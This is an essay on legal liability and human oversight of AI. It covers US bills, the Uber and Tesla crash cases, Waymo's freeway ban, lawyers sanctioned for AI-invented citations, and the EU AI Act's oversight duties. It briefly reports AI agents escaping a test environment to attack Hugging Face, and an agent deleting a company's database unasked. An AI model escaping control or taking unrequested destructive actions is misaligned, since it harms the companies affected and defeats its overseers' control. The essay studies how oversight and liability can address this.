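Liability became an urgent question in the United States in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. President Trump's administration responded that existing law was enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for "the creators" to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, drawing on Bloomberg reporting).

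Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took the same position on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to avoid liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

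Ferguson's comparison works for an agent that follows a bad instruction. It is less helpful for one that does something nobody asked for, as happened at PocketOS and Hugging Face. It also doesn't settle who told the agent what to do, because the developer trained it, the deployer configured it and a user typed the request.

The clearest gap is in the law on hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the Act fits autonomous agents badly because there may be no human who intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston told Bloomberg that, more broadly, agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

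If an AI agent stole a hospital's records, prosecutors would have nobody to charge. The hospital might still sue the company behind the agent for negligence, but it would have to prove that the company was careless, whereas a human hacker's victim only has to prove the hack.

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to change the law. The oldest proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that would make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable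 care". According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act in the autumn of 2026 to deal with hacking. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the act would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions.

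Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes furthest. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | Would reasonable care protect a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Against some claims |
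| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Yes |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No |

Each proposal leaves something out. A company that used an unmodified refund agent with a reckless spending limit would probably escape liability under the AI LEAD Act, although state negligence law would still apply. The Hawley–Murphy bill would fill the gap that Ohm described but would not help someone on a fraud register. The CLAIM Act, as reported, focuses on developers, although deployers often control the permissions that determine how much damage an error can do.

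Positions on AI liability don't follow party lines. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, disagrees with much of his party and the White House. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, agrees with the White House that existing laws already apply, though Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) presents her remarks as a demand for much tougher enforcement. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

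### Fault or strict liability

Herbosch gives the most developed case for keeping existing law and adjusting it, and disagrees with the many scholars who assume that AI is too unpredictable for ordinary rules on care and causation. Herbosch argues that courts have long handled complex products and uncertain causes, and that AI agents mostly resemble products courts already know. In Herbosch's view, the real differences are that some systems are unusually complex and opaque, and that many of their benefits go to people who don't pay for them.

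The last of these is a serious objection to strict liability. In the earlier example, the company earned $0.10 from screening a purchase and caused $0.20 of harm on average. Suppose each screening also saves other shops $0.15 by exposing real fraudsters, and the company can't charge them for it. The total benefit is $0.25, which exceeds the harm, so the screening is worth having. A strictly liable company would still abandon it, because it would pay for all the harm and receive less than half the benefit.

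A rule that is stricter for machines than for people could also keep worse decision-makers in place. If clerks get 2% of decisions wrong and an agent gets 1% wrong, but the company has to pay for all of the agent's errors and only the clerks' negligent ones, keeping the clerks may be cheaper. In "The Reasonable Computer" (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott therefore proposed that suppliers of machines safer than people should be liable for negligence instead of strictly liable. A court would compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done. Victims would also find this easier to argue than how engineers designed a neural network.

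But agents avoid many human mistakes and make some that no person would. An agent with half the clerks' error rate could look unreasonable in nearly every case that reached court because its rare errors are so strange. Abbott's test would then penalize the safer system, contrary to its purpose.

One argument for strict liability is that the company has information the victim lacks. To apply the negligence test, a court needs the agent's error rate, the share of errors the reviewers actually catch, and the cost of the safeguards the company didn't buy. The company can measure all of these, but the victim can't measure any of them, and someone who has lost $200 won't pay an expert to reconstruct them. Under strict liability, the company must use its own figures to decide which safeguards to buy, and it bears the cost if it gets them wrong.

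Strict liability isn't simple to apply either. The victim still has to show that the agent caused her loss, which may be hard if several companies' agents took part. And a company can't pay out more than it owns, so neither rule does much to deter a small firm from risking damage worth many times its assets.

Nobody has measured how these rules affect companies that use agents, so the choice depends on which assumptions fit the case. Strict liability suits the fraud register because the victims are outsiders who never agreed to deal with the agent and can't protect themselves, and the errors are frequent enough for the company to predict their cost. The argument for it is weaker when the victim is a business that chose a coding agent, decided what it could access and could have kept a backup. Herbosch similarly distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI, like the owner of a self-driving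 car, from those who don't, like a hospital patient who doesn't know that one is involved.

A strict liability rule also has to specify who pays. A deployer has much less reason to keep a refund limit at $100 if the developer pays for everything, and a developer has less reason to fix a weakness it sees across thousands of customers if the deployer does. A legislature could let the victim recover the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide it according to what each could have prevented. The victim would be paid before the companies settled their shares, which would require the same record of permissions, warnings and limits as a negligence claim.

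## When the human supervisor is held liable

A person whose job was to catch an AI system's error can be liable for it, as can the company that built or used the system. Drivers, lawyers and doctors had such duties long before AI took over part of their work, so their cases are the best guide to what happens when a supervisor misses an error. A driver has seconds to check, a radiologist has perhaps a minute for each scan, and a lawyer often has days.

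### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, with orders to watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez streamed a television show throughout the trip, looked down for nearly a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said she was checking Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone beside her, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

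*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal's comment on the case, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the car was still leaving a curve at that point and even a careful driver might not have seen her.

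Staying attentive for a whole shift was much harder. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

Uber's own choices also made the crash more likely. The software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20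 variations of Herzberg's path across the road.

Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If two operators independently look away for a third of the trip each, both are looking away only a ninth of the time. The cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a website about human factors in accidents, objects that this blames Vasquez and ignores the contributing factors. The objection has some merit, because the NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But the NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

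Prosecutors charged the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber. Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that the office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

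She was more than a moral crumple zone, because a person watching the road could probably have prevented the death or at least reduced the force of the impact. But the threat of punishment hadn't made her watch it. Arizona banned drivers from viewing video and Uber banned phones, yet Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Nobody was checking the cameras, so she had little reason to expect to be caught.

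After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car. It also installed cameras that alert the second operator and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. An alert within seconds gives a bored driver a more immediate reason to look up than a prosecution that takes five years, although the NTSB reported no measurements of drivers' attention before and after the change.

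### Dividing fault in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

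McGee settled with the victims before the trial. Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* reports that in August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If that is 33% of the total, the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing the amount Tesla has to pay to nearly twice those estimated losses.

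Tesla argued that it shouldn't be held responsible for a distracted driver's actions. The jury accepted that McGee was mostly at fault, but found that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had made it easier for drivers to stop paying attention. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal could still change the result. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, but the plaintiffs dispute this. The limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. In July 2026 business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), they object to any legal duty for carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry.

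Vasquez and McGee both took their eyes off the road because of a phone, but the verdict against Tesla gives a company a much stronger reason to prevent similar crashes than the outcome of Vasquez's case does. A carmaker that expects to pay for a third of the harm, and perhaps punitive damages, can justify spending more on cameras that detect inattention. The driver still bears most of the fault, so he still has a strong reason to watch the road.

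### Cars with no driver to blame

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the construction-site incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

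The department wrote the restriction into Waymo's permit, and the company then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second such halt of 2026. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

Regulators can restrict a permit even when no one was harmed or careless. A restriction also suits errors that come from shared software, because if one car misreads a construction closure, the rest of the fleet has the same weakness. Punishing three human drivers for the same mistake would have done little to stop the next driver from making it.

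A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still handle one situation badly, so the ban is consistent with the 82% figure. But a ban can lead to more deaths if passengers switch to more dangerous cars. To judge whether the ban was worthwhile, the department would need Waymo's crash rate on freeways, which may differ from its average on all roads.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for how the car drives. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

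Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, this person can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If a car can complete a journey with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee it.

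The car can hand over control by issuing a transition demand, a request that the user-in-charge start driving within a set period. It has to allow enough time and keep driving safely until the period ends. After that, the person becomes responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The car must still be able to cope safely if they don't.

Fairness then depends heavily on the length of that period. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A company that chose a ten-second limit would put the slower drivers at legal risk, even though the Act allowed them to stop watching the road.

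The Act wouldn't have protected either Vasquez or McGee, because Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both required a person's constant attention. But it makes marketing a car as self-driving without authorisation an offence, which should leave fewer drivers unsure whether they have to watch the road.

Most of this isn't yet in force. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government still has to write the detailed rules. In June 2025 it brought forward pilots of driverless taxis to spring 2026 and kept the second half of 2027 as its target for the full system.

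### Lawyers and invented citations

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. A language model can invent a case with a convincing name and quotation, but anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether the case exists.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such inventions. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database doesn't attempt to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

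The list also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the entries involving a lawyer recorded a professional sanction. Courts also ordered some lawyers to pay money, and the median was $3,000 among entries that gave an amount.

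The largest American sum was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them, which the court called a coverup. *AI hallucinations in court* (heise online, 2026) cites the case as a sign that penalties are getting harsher.

Courts often punish lawyers for how they respond after somebody finds the error. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also said an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty.

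Other courts and tribunals have ordered lawyers to pay costs or barred them from cases. A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over three filings, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. In Ontario, a disciplinary tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in Canada.

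The client may have more to lose than the lawyer. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

### Why invented citations continue

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mostly to better AI. He told Robert that, all things considered, there aren't many cases. But the most recent figures may still rise. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in the spring he described a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. His totals for the first two quarters are now higher, possibly because he found more decisions later. Courts also issue decisions weeks or months after the filings, so these figures can't show how well lawyers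 are checking today.

The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share the filer misses × share a court exposes

The figures below are invented, but they show how cases can rise as models improve.

| | Older AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 8% | 2% |
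| Share of those that the filer misses | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the rest that a court exposes | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded cases | 128 | 216 |
| Invented citations nobody catches (filings) | 192 | 144 |

The better AI makes a quarter as many errors per filing, yet recorded cases rise by more than two-thirds, and fewer fakes go unnoticed. The number of recorded cases could therefore rise even as courts become less likely to rely on a case that doesn't exist.

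Lawyers' greater use of AI almost certainly explains part of the growth since 2023, but nobody knows how many filings they now write with it. Specialist legal research tools also hallucinate. Leading products did so 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), although they may have improved since.

*More detection* comes partly from opponents, who have good reason to look. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opposing lawyer noticed that six cited cases didn't exist. In all, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. An award of costs like the one in New York gives opponents another reason to check citations, and Charlotin has built a tool that checks them automatically.

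There is some evidence of less checking, or at least that it is hard to get people to check. In April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then repeated it in the next sentence. Scientific American also describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT was bad at summarising academic sources and at complex maths. The students checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. In a Wharton experiment, cash rewards and feedback on each answer made people less likely to accept faulty AI answers, though some still did.

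The remaining errors may also be harder to find. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit warned in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it doesn't support will pass an ordinary citation check. To catch that error, the lawyer has to read the case, which may take half an hour instead of a minute.

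### Whether sanctions make lawyers check

The median penalty is too small to persuade a lawyer who thinks only about money to check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes a minute to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $100. If one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and courts penalise one in ten of those briefs, a $3,000 penalty costs the lawyer an average of $30 per unchecked brief. Being caught would have to cost $10,000 for checking to break even. If better AI reduced invented cases to one brief in a hundred, that figure would rise to $100,000.

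Suspension and public embarrassment can easily cost a lawyer that much, so sanctions may still work. But the quarterly figures can't separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help, because both groups use similar AI but only lawyers can lose a licence. If sanctions are working, cases involving lawyers should be falling faster than those involving people who represent themselves.

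Courts can also make checking part of the filing process. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 court rule that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who has to certify this separately can't easily claim to have forgotten to check. But people can certify a filing as automatically as they approve a prompt.

### Radiologists and mock jurors

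A radiologist has to read scans with the skill of a reasonably competent specialist. That standard allows for some misses, because even good radiologists miss visible cancers, as Evans and colleagues found. Few malpractice cases about diagnostic AI have reached a jury, so most of the evidence about liability comes from experiments.

Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 American adults act as mock jurors in a case of a missed brain bleed or cancer, and randomly varied what they learned about the AI. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong when it gave the all-clear (1% of the time) or when it raised an alarm (half the time). The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

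| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist got little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and the small differences from the version without AI could easily be due to chance. When the AI had found the problem, the effect was much larger and weakened the radiologist's defence. Information about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, more clearly for the brain bleed than for the cancer.

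These participants read a short description, heard no expert witnesses and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end before a trial. The percentages therefore don't predict how often radiologists would lose, and the differences between the rows are more informative.

The results give radiologists a reason to agree with an alarm they believe is false. If a radiologist dismisses it and is wrong, the AI's correct answer will be evidence against them. If they accept it and it is false, the patient has an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose a radiologist would dismiss 1,000 alarms, of which ten are real. Accepting them all would find ten more problems but would also lead to 990 unnecessary follow-ups. That might be worthwhile if the follow-up is another quick scan but not if it is a risky biopsy. Fear of being sued pushes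 the radiologist to accept the alarm in both cases.

But using AI can still reduce a radiologist's overall risk. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 brain bleeds, and every miss goes to trial, where the radiologist loses at the rates in the table. Without AI, the radiologist loses 56 cases. If the AI flags 80 of the bleeds and the radiologist accepts half of those alarms, the radiologist still misses 40 that the AI flagged and 20 that it didn't, and loses about 39 cases. In this example, the AI reduces lost cases as long as the radiologist accepts more than about a fifth of its correct alarms, even though a miss is harder to defend when the AI flagged it.

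Doctors may also have a legal reason to follow an AI's advice about treatment. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients were harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

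Neither experiment measured whether doctors check more carefully when they fear a lawsuit. Older evidence about malpractice law suggests that this fear can increase spending without improving care. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that after states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Their study predates diagnostic AI, but radiologists could similarly increase spending without improving care if they order tests mainly to avoid disagreeing with a machine.

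### When supervisor liability is workable

Holding a supervisor liable makes sense if the supervisor can do the check and has the power to stop the error, and if the check is a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. The refund reviewer in the table is the one described earlier, who gets four seconds for each request.

| Supervisor | Can the person do the check? | Is it cheap compared with the harm? | Can the person stop the error? |
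|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer checking that cases exist | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not filing |
| Test-car operator | Yes at any moment, but not reliably for hours | Yes | Usually, but the employer controls the safeguards |
| Radiologist reviewing an AI's alarm | Only partly, because scans can be ambiguous | It depends on the follow-up test | Yes, if the hospital allows enough time |
| Refund reviewer with four seconds | No | Only if the company allows more time | Not in practice |

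Holding the supervisor liable fits lawyers best, partly because an invented citation is strong evidence that nobody checked it. Suppose nine lawyers in ten look up every case and miss 1% of the fakes, while the tenth never checks. If all we know is that a lawyer filed a fake, there is about a 92% chance that the lawyer skipped the check. In the earlier example of refund reviewers, a missed error left only a 25% chance that the reviewer was careless. A court can therefore infer a lawyer's negligence from the mistake itself, but it would need to know what the reviewer did before finding the reviewer negligent.

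If an approval prompt shows that an agent's command will delete a customer database, and the supervisor has time to read the prompt, a penalty for approving the command without reading it is reasonable. If the prompt shows only a folder name, the same penalty would fall on careful and careless supervisors alike. An employer can make liability fairer by showing supervisors what the command will affect and giving them time to check it.

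## Rules that require human oversight

Most of the rules described so far apply once somebody has suffered a loss. Other rules require an organisation to supervise its AI from the start, and the organisation can break them even if the AI never harms anyone. The EU's AI Act will let regulators fine a company up to €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, for leaving high-risk AI without competent supervision. The regulator won't have to prove that a better supervisor would have caught a particular error, which is often the hardest part of a negligence claim. But the fine doesn't go to the victims, so they still need liability law to claim compensation.

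### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Refund agents and ordinary coding agents aren't classed as high-risk, so the duties wouldn't have applied to PocketOS's agent or Replit's. They would apply if the refund company used an agent to filter job applications.

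*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, overrule it, and stop it with a button or something similar. The stop must leave the system "in a safe state", which can be difficult with an agent. If somebody halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, each may hold half of them. A stop button is also useless against an action as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

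Article 14 requires that supervisors be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A developer might try to satisfy that wording with a paragraph in the manual, but this would probably achieve little, since a warning about rare hazards made no significant difference to the drivers in Kosovicheva's experiment.

The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, two competent people must each verify it separately. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people, and the Act doesn't specify what share of false matches they must catch. Governments can waive the second check for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm there.

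The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can name the person responsible without showing whether they have time to do the job.

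No article sets a maximum error rate. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare in the instructions. A deployer may therefore know that its hiring software is right 98% of the time but not know what share of the errors its human supervisors catch.

### The postponement

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules weren't ready.

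Some systems will be exempt for longer. A developer that sells the first copy of a hiring system before December 2027 can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers of agents often replace the underlying model, and regulators will have to decide when that counts as a significant change.

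The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to refund agents as well as high-risk systems. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### The right to human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a loan application would usually qualify, but refusing a $200 refund probably wouldn't.

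Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay somebody to click "approve". Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) quotes official guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further by holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

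Review on request is useful because the person asking often knows facts that the system missed, but it helps only those who ask. If software wrongly rejects 100 loan applicants, 30 of them request a review, and reviewers correct 80% of those 30 errors, then 76 applicants remain wrongly rejected.

### Green's critique

Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms and found two flaws. People seem unable to do the oversight that the policies expect. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and let the agencies that use them and the companies that sell them avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

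The first claim fits the later evidence about agents, including the experiment in which testers refused only about 14% of dangerous commands. Catching 14% of errors is better than catching none, but oversight does damage if an agency wrongly trusts it and so adopts a system that it would otherwise have rejected.

Suppose an agency will accept at most 40 wrong decisions in 10,000. A system makes 100, and the agency approves it on the assumption that supervisors will catch 80 of them. If they catch only 14, 86 wrong decisions get through, more than twice what the agency was willing to accept. A supervisor has also approved each of the 86, and the agency can blame that supervisor.

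In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score from a secret commercial formula that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It required written warnings about the formula's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. These safeguards protect defendants only if judges who have read the warnings can give the score the right weight, which the court assumed without testing.

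Green would make agencies justify the use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the system. This review would expose an unsupported 80% assumption, but it could delay an improvement if the agency's clerks make more errors than the badly supervised system. The agency should therefore have to measure its clerks' errors in the same way.

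### What a supervisor needs

Green's critique leaves open whether better working conditions would let people provide the required oversight. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh argue that supervisors of an agent need *knowledge* of what it can do and how it fails, and *observation* of its steps as well as its results. They also need *control* over what it may do, such as which files it can open, and the means of *intervention*, so they can pause it or undo its work before an error spreads.

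Passi and Singh found that developers concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is only useful if the person overseeing the agent can tell when to press it.

A biology laboratory provides an example of useful observation. An agent there had to work out from video when a fly's legs were on the ground. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they didn't, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong. But the plot could still look plausible if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. A test of his oversight would have to include both kinds of error.

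To oversee AI effectively, supervisors also have to be alert and want to do the work well, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's workshops, four groups of computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's marking of student tests, a high-risk use under the AI Act. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better displays, so they don't show how many wrong marks people missed.

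### How to test oversight

The best reply to Green is that an organisation can measure whether its oversight works. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A supervisor's qualifications and a stop button are only means to that end.

The most direct measure of whether oversight works is the catch rate on planted errors, which earlier sections discussed as a way to keep reviewers checking. A legal test needs enough planted errors to estimate that rate precisely. If supervisors catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. An employer can pool results from all its supervisors, because the legal question is whether the whole arrangement works.

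The test must also count correct decisions that supervisors overturn. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If supervisors correct 60 of the errors but also overturn 1% of the correct decisions, they introduce 99 new errors. That leaves 139 wrong decisions, 39 more than if there had been no supervisors.

Time per decision is easier to record. A supervisor who has to review 10,000 decisions in a 40-hour week has about 14 seconds for each, even without breaks. A long time doesn't prove that anybody read the case, since the screen may have been left open. But if the log records four seconds for a file that takes a minute to read, nobody read it properly.

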